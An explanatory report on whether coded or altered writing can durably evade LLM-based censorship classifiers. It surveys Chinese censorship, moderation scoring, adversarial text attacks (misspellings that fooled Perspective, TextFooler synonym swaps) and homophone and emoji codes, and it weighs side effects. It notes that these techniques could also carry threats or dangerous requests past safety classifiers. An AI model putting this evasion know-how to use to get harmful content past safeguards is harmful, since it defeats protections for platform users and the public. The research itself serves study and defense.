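# Durable evasion of language-model censorship: how it could work, how long it could last, and its side effects

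## The proposal and the terms it rests on

Censorship is the suppression of speech by an authority that objects to its content. On the internet, most of a censor's work is finding, among millions of posts and messages, the few that a government wants gone. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do this because they can grade a text against a written rule. Durable evasion of language-model censorship means writing in ways that people understand but LLMs misclassify, and that keep working after the censor learns of them.

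The proposal to study such evasion comes at the end of Ethan Edwards's *Large Language Models Will Be Great for Censorship*, an essay posted on 21 August 2023 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI risk. Edwards argued that human censors had always been too few and too bored to read everything. The essay's best example is *What Is to Be Done?*, an 1863 novel that Lenin loved. Nikolay Chernyshevsky wrote it in a Tsarist prison, and both the prison censor and the publication censor let it through. Edwards told GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to play a Tsarist censor and gave it passages from the book. GPT-4 found nothing wrong with a passage about the protagonist's struggle, but it flagged one about a seamstresses' commune as potentially subversive. This is more a demonstration than a test, because GPT-4's training data very likely included the novel and writing about its reputation.

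Edwards saw no real way to stop states from adopting such systems, mainly because they are cheap and fast, and suggested one kind of mitigation, "techniques that can consistently fool LLMs and are difficult to patch". Edwards called them "a worthy area for research" and warned that they might have "other externalities". The proposal is one sentence long. Edwards gave no example of a technique and did not mention who might bear the externalities, which is the economists' word for effects, good or bad, on outsiders. They are called "side effects" from here on. A patch is any change by the classifier's operator that stops a technique from working.

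### How a rule becomes a score

An LLM classifier is a large language model used to sort texts into categories, such as allowed and banned. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works at Meta. The operator combines an instruction ("review this post"), the policy, and the content into one prompt. The paper's sample prompt also includes the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts, so the model may have much more information than the post itself provides.

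A language model works by giving a probability to every word that could come next. If the prompt ends with a question that calls for Yes or No, the operator can read off the probabilities of those two words and turn them into a score. Google's ShieldGemma Team (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, used this formula:

$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + \alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + e^{LL(\text{No})/T} + 2\alpha}$$

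Here *LL* is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a word, and *T* and *α* are settings that the operator can raise to pull the score towards one half. With *T* = 1 and *α* = 0, the values Google used in its tests, the score is the probability of Yes divided by the combined probability of Yes and No. If the model assigns 0.6 to Yes, 0.2 to No and the remaining 0.2 to other words, the score is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

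The operator turns scores into decisions by picking a threshold and flagging every text that scores at or above it, so a post with a score of 0.75 is flagged at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.8. Outsiders often cannot tell where the threshold lies. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how moderation tools treat slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed, gives ShieldGemma's threshold as 0.5 but reports that OpenAI's moderation tool has public categories and a hidden decision boundary.

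Thresholds work less well on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model writes Yes or No. Liu and colleagues found that the scores then cluster near 0 and 1, so moving the threshold changes little. One of their remedies was to have the model give a first verdict, answer smaller questions about the evidence, and then give a final verdict. On one task, with the threshold set so that 90% of flags were right, this raised the share of violations caught from 5% to 59%.

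OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers train older classifiers on thousands of examples labelled by people, and the classifier has to infer the rule from the labels. Changing the rule means training it again. A model that reads the policy each time needs only an edited policy, so an operator can respond to a new evasion technique by adding a sentence. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that reasoning over every post is slow and expensive. OpenAI itself uses small, fast classifiers to select what the larger model should examine.

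### What the errors add up to

A false positive is a permitted text that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a banned text that it passes. Raising the threshold for flagging gives fewer false positives and more false negatives.

When banned posts are rare, most of a classifier's flags can be wrong even if its error rates are fairly low. If 1,000 of 1,000,000 posts break the rule, a classifier that catches 90% of the banned posts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 900 posts correctly and 9,990 wrongly.

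| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned posts | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Innocent posts | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All posts | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags, about 8%, are right. Lowering the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to nearly half, while catching all 1,000 banned posts would raise it only to 9%. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) make the same calculation for Pinterest in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, and for this reason they tune their prompts mainly to reduce false positives.

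Measured rates can be much worse than those in the table. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Haiku, a small Anthropic model, labelled about 1.25 million comments from news sites. It caught 65% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 19% of the others. At those rates, the million posts above would yield about 650 correct flags and 188,000 wrong ones. Toxicity is a vague category, though, and a classifier with a narrower rule might do much better.

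Wrong flags may not bother a censor much. If human reviewers check the flags, they read 10,890 posts instead of a million, so the classifier cuts their work about ninetyfold even though only 8% of its flags are right. If nobody checks, Edwards argued, censorship can still work without being accurate, because people grumble and learn to avoid whatever gets flagged. Dobi and colleagues write that false positives at Pinterest are rarely harmless material and mostly lie close to the policy line. Under a political rule, posts close to the line would be mild complaints, which a censor may also want to suppress.

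Still, a government that wants its citizens to shop, work and chat online undermines that goal whenever it blocks an ordinary message. This affects how long an evasion technique can last, because a patch that stops the technique may also flag innocent posts.

### Three uses of the same tool

In this report, a censor is a state, or a company acting on its orders, that suppresses speech for political reasons. Content moderation is a platform's removal or demotion of posts that break its own rules or the law, such as spam, threats and harassment. The two can be hard to distinguish where the law itself is repressive. Platforms now use AI for much of their moderation, with disputed results. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports complaints from Meta employees that the company's AI systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down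 posts that should stay up. Meta replies that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, since average performance can improve while performance in some languages remains poor.

A safety classifier screens an AI model's inputs or outputs for dangerous content, such as help with making a weapon. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Fable models, and when they block a request, a less capable model may answer instead. The company deliberately accepts many false positives. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a "safety margin" in which the classifiers trigger even on some requests that the company knows are probably benign. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the model launched with almost all biology questions blocked because misuse in that field could be catastrophic.

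These operators want very different things, but they can all use the same software. Consider an invented post:

> The mayor's cousin built the bridge that fell. Town square, six tonight. Bring a piece of it with you.

A censor's policy might ban calls to gather against officials. A platform's might ban threats of violence. An AI developer's might ban help with planning an attack, which becomes relevant if the writer asks a chatbot to make the post punchier. Each operator puts its policy and the post into a prompt and gets back a score. The censor's policy plainly covers the post, but whether the other two do depends on whether people mean to keep the pieces of bridge as mementos or throw them at someone. The scores may therefore differ, but only because the policies differ. The calculation doesn't depend on who wrote the policy or what happens to the post's writer afterwards.

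Some developers build for this flexibility. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, trained a classifier on identical posts with opposite labels under different policies, so that it could succeed only by following the policy it was given. They wrote moderate policies on subjects such as hate speech and harassment, then stricter and laxer versions of each. Anyone can download the classifier and run it on a single consumer graphics card, so a small online community can enforce its own standards instead of Facebook's. The developers admit that authoritarian governments could use such a model too. They suggest licences that forbid mass surveillance, but they recognise that enforcement is a problem, and a state that jails people for their posts is unlikely to comply.

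Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, call the whole family of methods for controlling AI models, including safety classifiers, "purpose-agnostic tools". They distinguish misuse from proper use by whether an application violates internationally recognised human rights, or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who have no say. These tests concern the operator's conduct, but an evasion technique acts on the software, so one that gets the bridge post past a censor may also get a real threat past a platform. Operators run different models with different policies and thresholds, so a technique that works against one need not work against another, but the risk is there from the start.

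### Five premises

An evasion technique is a repeatable way of writing a message so that a classifier allows it and the intended readers still understand it. The case for researching such techniques depends on five claims, which the following sections test in turn.

1. Language models strengthen censors. If keyword lists and human readers already did the job, or if states could not get reliable work out of the models, there would be little to counter.
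2. People can understand some texts that classifiers consistently misread. "Consistently" is the demanding word. The classifier in the worked example missed 100 banned posts, but a writer who cannot predict which posts will slip through has no technique.
3. Some of these techniques resist patching. What matters is durability: how long a technique keeps working once the operator knows of it, and what it costs the operator to stop it.
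4. The techniques would help people who live under censorship. A message has to reach readers who can make sense of it, and a writer who gets past the classifier may still face the police.
5. The side effects are acceptable or manageable. Spammers, harassers and people who want dangerous help from an AI model all have reasons to get past a classifier.

Evidence for one of these claims can count against another. A technique helps many people only if many people learn it, and then the censor can learn it too. Durability also has a drawback, because if a censor cannot patch its classifier against a technique, a platform that uses a similar classifier to detect threats may be unable to do so either.

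Some people would accept that tradeoff. Ball and Hackemann describe, but do not share, the view that jailbreaks (prompts that get around an AI model's safeguards) are a kind of "freedom insurance". On this view, jailbreaks are like virtual private networks, which let people reach blocked websites but which criminals also use. The comparison extends easily to evading a censor's classifier, but it depends on the techniques existing and lasting.

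## What language models change for a censor

The first premise is that language models strengthen censors. How much they add depends on what censors could already do, and the best account of that comes from a 2013 experiment in China. King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*, opened accounts on 100 Chinese social media sites, submitted 1,200 handwritten posts and tracked what happened to each. They also set up their own private site using forum software that many Chinese sites use, and the software company's support staff answered their questions about how to censor it properly.

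### Keyword lists and human readers

On most sites, software compared each new post with a list of keywords. It held any post that matched for a human censor, who usually read it within a day or two and either published or deleted it. Other posts went online at once, though a censor could still delete them, usually within about 24 hours. Sixty-six of the 100 sites held back at least some posts. The software held 40% of the researchers' posts, and 63% of those, or about a quarter of all their posts, never appeared.

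The keyword lists were bad at finding the posts censors wanted to remove. Censors removed posts about protests and similar events 20 to 40 percentage points more often than posts about other news, whether the writer supported the government or attacked it. The keyword lists accounted for almost none of that difference. If anything, the software held slightly more posts that favoured the government, because the government's admirers and critics use the same words. Human readers then had to correct the software's mistakes.

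A keyword list would also have missed the invented post about the fallen bridge, because "mayor", "bridge" and "square" appear in thousands of innocent posts and no sensible blocklist would include them. A human censor would see at once that the writer is calling people to gather. An LLM classifier may detect this too, which is the main thing it adds to a keyword list.

Human readers are expensive, however. The software company advised the researchers to hire two or three censors for every 50,000 users, and King and colleagues used that ratio to estimate that Chinese internet firms employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors. In a talk the same year, *Reverse Engineering Chinese Censorship*, King (2014) put the total at about 200,000, including government employees.

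Human readers are also slow, so a post can spread before anyone deletes it, as still happened in 2025. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes how microphones at a military parade that September picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Talk of "150 years old" surged on Chinese platforms before the authorities suppressed it. One WeChat user then sent a colleague a joke about Xi and immortality. The message vanished from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague, and the same thing happened when another user tried the phrase. So WeChat can stop a private message before delivery, but apparently only after somebody has noticed the topic.

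### The price of machine reading

In an essay, Edwards estimated the time or money needed to read 120,000 words, roughly what the *New York Times* publishes in a day. A fast human reader would need about six hours. In 2023, GPT-4 could do it for $7.20, and the weaker model behind ChatGPT for $0.36.

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, so 120,000 words come to about 160,000 tokens. In spring 2025, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that January, cost $2.19 per million tokens of output, according to *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues. At that price, the 120,000 words cost 35 cents, about a twentieth of Edwards's figure for GPT-4. Even this is probably too high for late 2026, because the price is old and developers usually charge less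 for the text a model reads than for the text it writes.

The operator also pays for the policy in each prompt and for any reasoning the model writes. Suppose that these and the post itself come to 1,000 tokens each time:

| Posts classified | Tokens | Cost at $2.19 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | $2.19 |
| 1 million | 1 billion | $2,190 |
| 100 million | 100 billion | $219,000 |

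A site with 100 million posts a day would pay about $80 million a year to check them all with an LLM. That is a trivial sum for the Chinese state, which spent $198.5 billion on "stability maintenance", or public security, in 2019, according to a Taiwanese institute's estimate cited by Law. But Chinese companies do most of their own censoring, and $80 million is a lot for a company to spend when a keyword list does the same job, though badly, for almost nothing. A cheap first filter that passed one post in twenty to the LLM would cut the cost of the LLM to $4 million a year.

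Using language models to read posts more cheaply may not make censorship as a whole much cheaper. Law writes that it remains unclear whether AI has significantly reduced China's spending on stability maintenance, partly because companies still need people to judge ambiguous posts.

### Evidence of use

The most specific evidence that somebody in China has given this work to LLMs is a leak. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found a collection of articles and prompts on an unsecured server linked to Baidu, the Chinese search company. According to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025), the 300-gigabyte collection held 133,000 items, and the prompts were instructions to AI models on how to classify and rank sensitive content.

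China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) analyses a small part of it. Each article came with the same prompt, which told the model to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator" and choose one of 38 categories. Some categories, such as sport and culture, were harmless. The three with the highest priority were military affairs, social developments and current affairs. The articles under social developments included advice for families whose relatives Shanghai police had detained without charge. The researchers tried the prompt on Baidu's chatbot, which returned a category in a format that other software could read.

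The leak is good evidence that somebody was using LLMs to sort political news. It is weaker evidence of censorship, since the model was prompted to identify a subject, not to decide whether to delete anything. The prompt's stated purpose was "public opinion monitoring", an industry that sells local officials and companies reports on what people are angry about. China Media Project could not confirm whether Baidu had built the collection or whether a regulator had ordered it.

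Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The party's AI* that AI now carries out much of China's online censorship and can delete banned material within seconds. They wrote the report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank founded by the Australian government. Chinese law makes each company responsible for what its users post, so Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have built censorship tools. They also sell these tools to smaller firms, which no longer have to build their own.

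Ryan and colleagues also reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for human content reviewers. Companies still hire people to interpret satire, new political sensitivities and coded language, whose intended meaning differs from its surface meaning. The think tank expects better AI to reduce this need. However, its definition of AI includes older classifiers as well as LLMs, so readers can't tell from its conclusion how much of the work LLMs do.

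China's Ethnic Unity Law, which came into force on 1 July 2026, may increase the demand for language models in censorship. It bans acts that "undermine ethnic unity or create ethnic division", terms that Amnesty International's *China* (2026) criticises as broad and undefined. An LLM can be given such a phrase as it stands, without anyone having to turn it into a list of keywords. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) argues that only AI could realistically supply the labour to enforce a law this broad.

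They also think AI is worse at policing than most people assume, especially in minority languages. The models they tested would still write hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian on request. A model that doesn't refuse such requests could still recognise hate speech in other people's posts, but the result suggests that the developers put little safety work into those languages.

Commercial developers have little reason to do more, because the markets are small. The state is therefore paying for models that can monitor Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, as Ryan and colleagues found. Phayul's *China accelerates DeepZang AI upgrades under ‘ethnic integration’ agenda* (2026) reports that work on DeepZang, a Tibetan-language AI system, was speeding up in October. Lopez and Ottinger conclude that the state's progress hasn't reached the commercial models people use. For now, someone writing in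 Kazakh may find it easier to evade censorship than someone writing in Mandarin. That advantage could disappear without any breakthrough if the state pays for enough training data.

The evidence from other countries is thinner. Law describes leaked documents, analysed by the research group InterSecLab, which show that China exports censorship systems with AI built into several layers. The AI flags suspicious users and patterns in network traffic, and human analysts check its alerts. But this mostly involves monitoring how people use the network, which doesn't require a model that understands what they write.

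A small American case comes closer to what Edwards had in mind. In 2023 a new state law required school officials in Mason City, Iowa, to remove library books that described sex acts. The officials asked ChatGPT whether particular books did, and withdrew those for which it answered yes. They gave it only the titles, so its answers depended on what it had learned about each book in training. Like the Tsar's censors, the officials had too many books to read, and they accepted a poor method that spared them the reading.

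### Blocklists inside chatbots

Chinese AI companies have to censor their own chatbots, and they could use LLMs to do it. Ablove and colleagues found that in March 2025 the companies still relied heavily on something that behaved like a keyword list.

The researchers worked with three experts on Chinese censorship to write 80 sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. A program typed each of the 240 versions into each of five chatbots five times, opening a new chat every time. The researchers also decrypted the traffic between their browser and the chatbot company's server to see whether a block came before or after the chatbot answered. Sometimes they could also read an answer that the chatbot's web page had hidden. The table gives the number of questions that each service blocked at least once.

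| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | Total (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 |

When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question before answering it, the chatbot did so all five times the researchers asked. This consistency is only weak evidence of keyword filtering, because an LLM classifier can also return the same verdict every time. Stronger evidence is that every question blocked at this stage contained a keyword, or a combination of keywords, that triggered the block by itself. The researchers eventually got altered versions of all the blocked questions past the filters.

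The services blocked answers inconsistently. In 349 cases, a service blocked its answer to a question at least once in five runs, but it blocked the answer in all five runs in only 29 of them. Chatbots word their answers differently each time, so a forbidden name may appear in one run and not in the next. When asked "Who is the leader of China?", Qwen once gave a bland sentence naming Xi Jinping, which the service replaced with a warning about inappropriate content. It is hard to see why a classifier that judged the sentence by its meaning would have blocked it, unless its policy banned any mention of Xi.

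Companies with some of the best language models in China likely use such a crude filter partly because the models' own political judgement was unreliable. When Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen why Qin Gang had lost his post as foreign minister, it once called the change a normal rotation of officials and four times cited reports of an extramarital affair. A company that answers to a regulator may prefer a list because its mistakes are consistent. Lists also work well on coded language once the censor knows the code. Four of the services blocked the question "What does 'May 35th' mean?" in both forms of Chinese. The phrase means 4 June, the date of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

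These results don't apply directly to social media. A chatbot has to answer within seconds, so its operator has a strong reason to avoid slow classifiers, while a platform can publish a post and check it a minute later. The chatbot services also change often, and the tests took place in one week of 2025. Still, the tests are the most direct measurements here of filters in operation, and those filters resembled King's keyword lists more than Edwards's tireless reader. A writer in China may have to get past a keyword list, an LLM and a human, in which case wording that confuses only the LLM won't be enough.

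Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, describes another obstacle, the "authoritarian data problem". The more thoroughly a state suppresses dissent, the fewer examples of it the state has to train classifiers on. People censor themselves or switch to puns and euphemisms. Posts from foreign platforms only partly fill the gap, because people write differently there. Law finds some hope in this problem.

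A shortage of examples most affects classifiers that learn from labelled posts, so it may encourage censors to adopt LLMs, which can work from a written policy. An LLM might work out the meaning of a newly invented pun from context or, like WeChat's filter, it might miss the pun until a person notices it.

### Fear and propaganda

If people are frightened enough, they censor themselves, and a better classifier may add little. The Chinese experiment provides some support for this. King and colleagues found that even the companies were unsure exactly what the government wanted them to remove. They suggest the uncertainty may be partly deliberate, because people stay further away from a vague line than from a clear one.

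Yet fear evidently wasn't enough, since Chinese firms paid tens of thousands of people to read posts. Those readers also left up a great deal of harsh criticism. King and colleagues think the central government found it useful because angry posts show which local officials are corrupt or incompetent and need replacing. A censor who wants to keep the complaints and delete the calls to protest needs accuracy, which keyword lists lacked. Private companies also had reason to want accuracy because they needed users, and they held back fewer posts than government sites did.

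The posts in that experiment date from 2013, and the censors may have become less tolerant since. WeChat blocked a joke about Xi's immortality that nobody could mistake for a call to protest. If the aim is now to remove anything disrespectful, accuracy matters less. LLMs could still add to people's fear, because it may no longer be safe to assume that nobody has time to read private messages. Human censors usually don't, but a model that costs $2.19 per million tokens may be able to read them.

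The other doubt is whether deletion still matters much, since a government that can bury a post under many others has less need to delete it. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes a Chinese industry that manages public opinion for profit, partly with fake social media activity. Its networks have drowned out news of protests in China and harassed dissidents, and its companies have begun to use generative AI. *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), an interview published by Global Issues, makes the broader charge that the state uses such tools to shape what people believe.

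But propaganda is weaker when other people are free to contradict it. During Brazil's Operation Car Wash, politicians from the ruling party played down the corruption at Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company. Journalists went through the financial records and published what they found, and many politicians went to prison. A government that could have silenced the journalists would have found it easier to play down the corruption.

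Propagandists also have to find discussion of a protest before they can flood it with other posts, and an LLM classifier can do that as readily as it can pick posts for deletion. The leaked prompts, which were used to sort articles for public opinion monitoring, would suit either purpose. An evasion technique that hid a conversation from the classifier would therefore make it harder to flood as well as to delete, as long as the people it was meant for could still find it.

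## Texts that people understand and classifiers misread

The second premise is that people can understand some texts that classifiers consistently misread. Let *x* be a post that a censor's policy bans, such as the one about the fallen bridge, and let *x′* be a rewritten version of it. Write *F* for the classifier's decision and *M* for what an intended reader takes a text to mean. The rewrite succeeds if

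$$F(x)=\text{banned},\qquad F(x')=\text{allowed},\qquad M(x')=M(x)$$

A technique is a rule *t* that turns any banned post into a rewritten one, and it is consistent if it nearly always works:

$$\Pr\big[F(t(x))=\text{allowed and } M(t(x))=M(x)\big]\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon$$

This probability is taken over the texts people want to send, the classifiers a censor might use, and repeated runs of one classifier, since a model can judge the same text differently each time. The failure rate *ε* has to be small for anyone who posts often. If each post has a 90% chance of getting past the classifier and failures are independent, a writer has a 35% chance of getting ten posts through in a row.

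*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) defines success in much the same way, as a rewrite that fools the model and meets whatever constraints the attacker needs. The constraints it discusses are preserving the meaning, staying grammatical, changing few characters, and not looking tampered with. Only preserving the meaning is essential here. People who download a pirated document know that somebody has altered it and don't care, and people who want to read a banned post may put up with strange wording too. A human censor who notices it may investigate, though.

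A classifier can misread a text because of a quirk in how it learned, or because it lacks something the readers know.

### Errors that only machines make

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a classifier err without changing what the input means to people. In an example from Morris and colleagues, BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, correctly labelled this film review as negative: "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." Changing "film" to "films" made BERT label it positive.

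Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced such errors to the way classifiers learn. Training rewards a classifier only for being right, so it uses any pattern that predicts the answer, including patterns that people cannot see. Suppose the correct label *y* is +1 or −1, and *f(x)* measures how strongly a pattern appears in *x*. The pattern is useful if it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if it still agrees after an adversary has made the most damaging small change *δ*:

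$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho \qquad\qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\big]\ge\gamma$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over all examples, and *ρ* and *γ* are positive numbers. A pattern that is useful but not robust helps the classifier with ordinary inputs, but a small change to the input can make the pattern mislead it.

The researchers tested this on photographs. They altered each one slightly so that a standard classifier mistook it for something else, such as a dog for a cat. They then relabelled it with the classifier's wrong answer, so every label looked wrong to a person. A new classifier trained on these photographs still classified 44% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 95% after normal training and 10% for guessing among the ten classes. The alterations must therefore have contained real information about what cats look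 like, in a form that people cannot see.

This would also explain why an alteration that fools one classifier often fools another. Models that learn from similar data pick up similar fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the mislabelled photographs, and the kinds that learned most from the photographs were also fooled most often by the alterations. This matters to a writer who cannot experiment on the censor's classifier, because a rewrite that fools a freely available model might also fool the censor's.

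The explanation may be incomplete. Ilyas and colleagues allow for other causes, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes the errors to superposition, in which a network stores more patterns than it can keep separate. The larger problem for a writer is that readers can see every changed word, whereas thousands of pixels in a photograph can all change imperceptibly.

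Early attacks on text filters were cruder. Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, took nine insulting phrases from the demonstration page of Perspective, Google's tool for scoring how toxic a comment is. They misspelled the insults or broke them up with spaces and punctuation, and the scores fell from 79–91% to 2–20%. An edit that worked in one phrase was likely to work in another, so an attacker could have compiled a dictionary of effective edits.

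Perspective apparently scored text on the insulting words it recognised, regardless of what the text meant. It gave most misspelled or random words the same toxicity score, 34%, and it gave "It's not stupid and wrong" 83%. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) also exploits the tool's weakness in handling negation, and reports that the tool had not improved significantly since the 2017 attack.

LLMs cope much better with bad spelling. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19 and disguised up to five of the most telling words in each. When they respelled the words, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, still flagged over 80% of the statements even at the highest level of disguise. Operators can also train a model specifically to find camouflaged words. *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (Huertas-García,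 Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2023) describes one for several European languages that had an F1 score of 0.88. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flags that are right, and recall, the share of targets that the model catches.

Hosseini's group could also see the score after every try, which few people under censorship can do. Without that feedback, people are bad at guessing what will be censored. Ng, Feldman and Peng (2020), in *Linguistic Fingerprints of Internet Censorship*, showed 37 people 800 posts with sensitive keywords from Weibo, the Chinese microblogging site, which had censored half of them. The participants expected censorship for only 24% of the posts that Weibo had censored and 16% of those it had left up. Many writers would therefore not know which of their posts needed a disguise.

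### Rewrites that lose the meaning

A program can also swap words for synonyms instead of misspelling them. One such program, TextFooler, keeps swapping until the classifier's output changes. It succeeded against BERT on 87% of a set of short film reviews, but Morris and colleagues found that many of the new reviews no longer meant the same thing. For example, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and it's hard to call it a mistake if BERT classifies the two differently.

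The researchers asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they agreed that the rewrites kept the original meaning. TextFooler's rewrites averaged 3.3, where 4 meant "agree". The researchers then restricted TextFooler to very close synonyms and sentences that passed a grammar checker. The average rating on the film reviews rose above 4, but its success rate at fooling the classifier fell from 87% to 11%. On business reviews, the success rate fell from 93% to 5%.

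Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a larger test, with 378 readers and nine rewriting programs. The readers judged whether reviews were positive or negative. They got 89% of the originals right but only 72% of the rewrites, and they thought a computer had altered 60% of the rewrites. Readers did little better than chance on the output of two of the programs, but they got 86% of TextFooler's rewrites right, close to their score on the originals.

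That seems to contradict the ratings Morris's judges gave TextFooler because the two tests measured different things. A reader can tell that a reviewer liked a film without understanding what the reviewer said about it. The stricter test is more relevant to a call to meet in the town square at six, because readers need to understand the place and time.

Rewrites also have to fool a classifier that the writer has never seen, and the evidence on this is discouraging. In *Elephant in the Room* (2020), the attack whose rewrites transferred best between models did badly in human tests of content preservation and fluency. Operators can also defend their classifiers. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) reports that TextFooler cut an undefended BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 92.1% to 10.3%, while a BERT defended with Text-CRS kept 84.4%.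 The defence lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by only 0.6 points.

These experiments mostly attacked BERT and related models, which are much weaker than the models a censor could use now. A modern LLM would also write far better paraphrases than a program that swaps synonyms, so the share of faithful rewrites that get through could have risen or fallen. But the better a classifier gets at judging meaning, the less a writer can gain by changing only the words. A writer could still evade it with a text whose meaning readers can work out but the model can't.

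### Puns and slang

Readers of coded language have to infer what the writer means. Suppose the people in the town with the fallen bridge have always called their main square "the kitchen". After a week of talk about crumbling concrete, they would understand the post "Kitchen at six, bring crumbs" as a call to bring pieces of concrete to the square at six. An LLM could work this out only if the slang appeared in its training data or the prompt included enough context.

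Chinese has many words that sound alike, which makes it good for puns. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026) studies Chinese reviews of American businesses on Google Maps, where some customers hide their complaints. The phrase for "not tasty", *bu hao chi*, sounds like *bao chi*, or "newspaper eat", when said quickly. If a customer writes "newspaper eat" in English, a Chinese speaker may get the joke, but the restaurant's owner probably won't.

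A new code is safest while few people know it. Wan and colleagues found 184 different coded expressions, of which 111 appeared only once and the most popular appeared 102 times. They argue that funny, easily recognised codes spread and then conceal less, because more outsiders understand them. Obscure codes conceal more but are harder to understand. One reviewer wrote a row of emoji whose names, read aloud in Chinese, sound like a sentence comparing ginger to ginseng. Even the native-speaking annotators found such cases difficult.

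Puns worked against older filters, and in a 2015 experiment they kept posts on Weibo for longer. By 2024 they were less effective against LLMs. In *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) took 4,582 Chinese sentences, half of them offensive, and used a program to replace 30% of the characters with sound-alikes. In a second version, the program used emoji. They measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for offensive and inoffensive sentences. With instructions in Chinese, GPT-4o scored 0.80 on the originals, 0.73 on the sound-alikes and 0.75 on the emoji. With instructions in English, the emoji lowered its score more, from 0.76 to 0.62. By contrast, matching against a list of offensive words scored only 0.30 on the originals and almost zero on the sound-alikes.

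GPT-4o's most revealing mistake in that study involved a sentence that used the name of a toy-filled chocolate egg as a slur for overweight women. GPT-4o interpreted it as a humorous remark about the toy. The model hadn't learned the slur, so pronunciation was no help.

The sound-alikes in ToxiCloakCN came from a dictionary, and Xiao and colleagues did not test how well people could read them. *Lost in Pronunciation* (2025), which collects disguised insults from real social media posts, argues that the sound-alikes people make up are more ambiguous and inventive. The Google Maps reviews are a better test because real customers wrote them for real readers.

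Wan and colleagues gave five models a definition of coded language and some examples, then asked which of 7,744 reviews contained it. 900 of the reviews did. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best overall, catching 79% of the coded reviews, and 77% of its flags were correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 92%, but a third of its flags were wrong. A Qwen model small enough for a censor to run very cheaply caught only 43%. All the reviews date from 2022 or earlier, so the codes were not new.

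The models also had to say which kinds of code each review used. These are DeepSeek-V3.2's results:

| Kind of code | Reviews | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phrase that sounds like another phrase | 333 | 48% | 46% |
| Meaningless characters that sound like a phrase | 292 | 62% | 57% |
| Letters or phonetic symbols in place of characters | 200 | 47% | 56% |
| Emoji in place of words | 48 | 36% | 50% |
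| Apparent gibberish | 47 | 84% | 66% |
| Characters that look like other characters | 34 | 32% | 94% |
| Sound-alikes between languages | 7 | 25% | 100% |

The model detected puns least often when they were made of ordinary phrases. A reader can tell from meaningless characters that something is hidden. But the Chinese for "fried chicken" sounds like the word for "super", and fried chicken is normal in a restaurant review. The last two rows are based on few reviews, and their low precision shows that the model found those codes partly by flagging many reviews that did not contain them.

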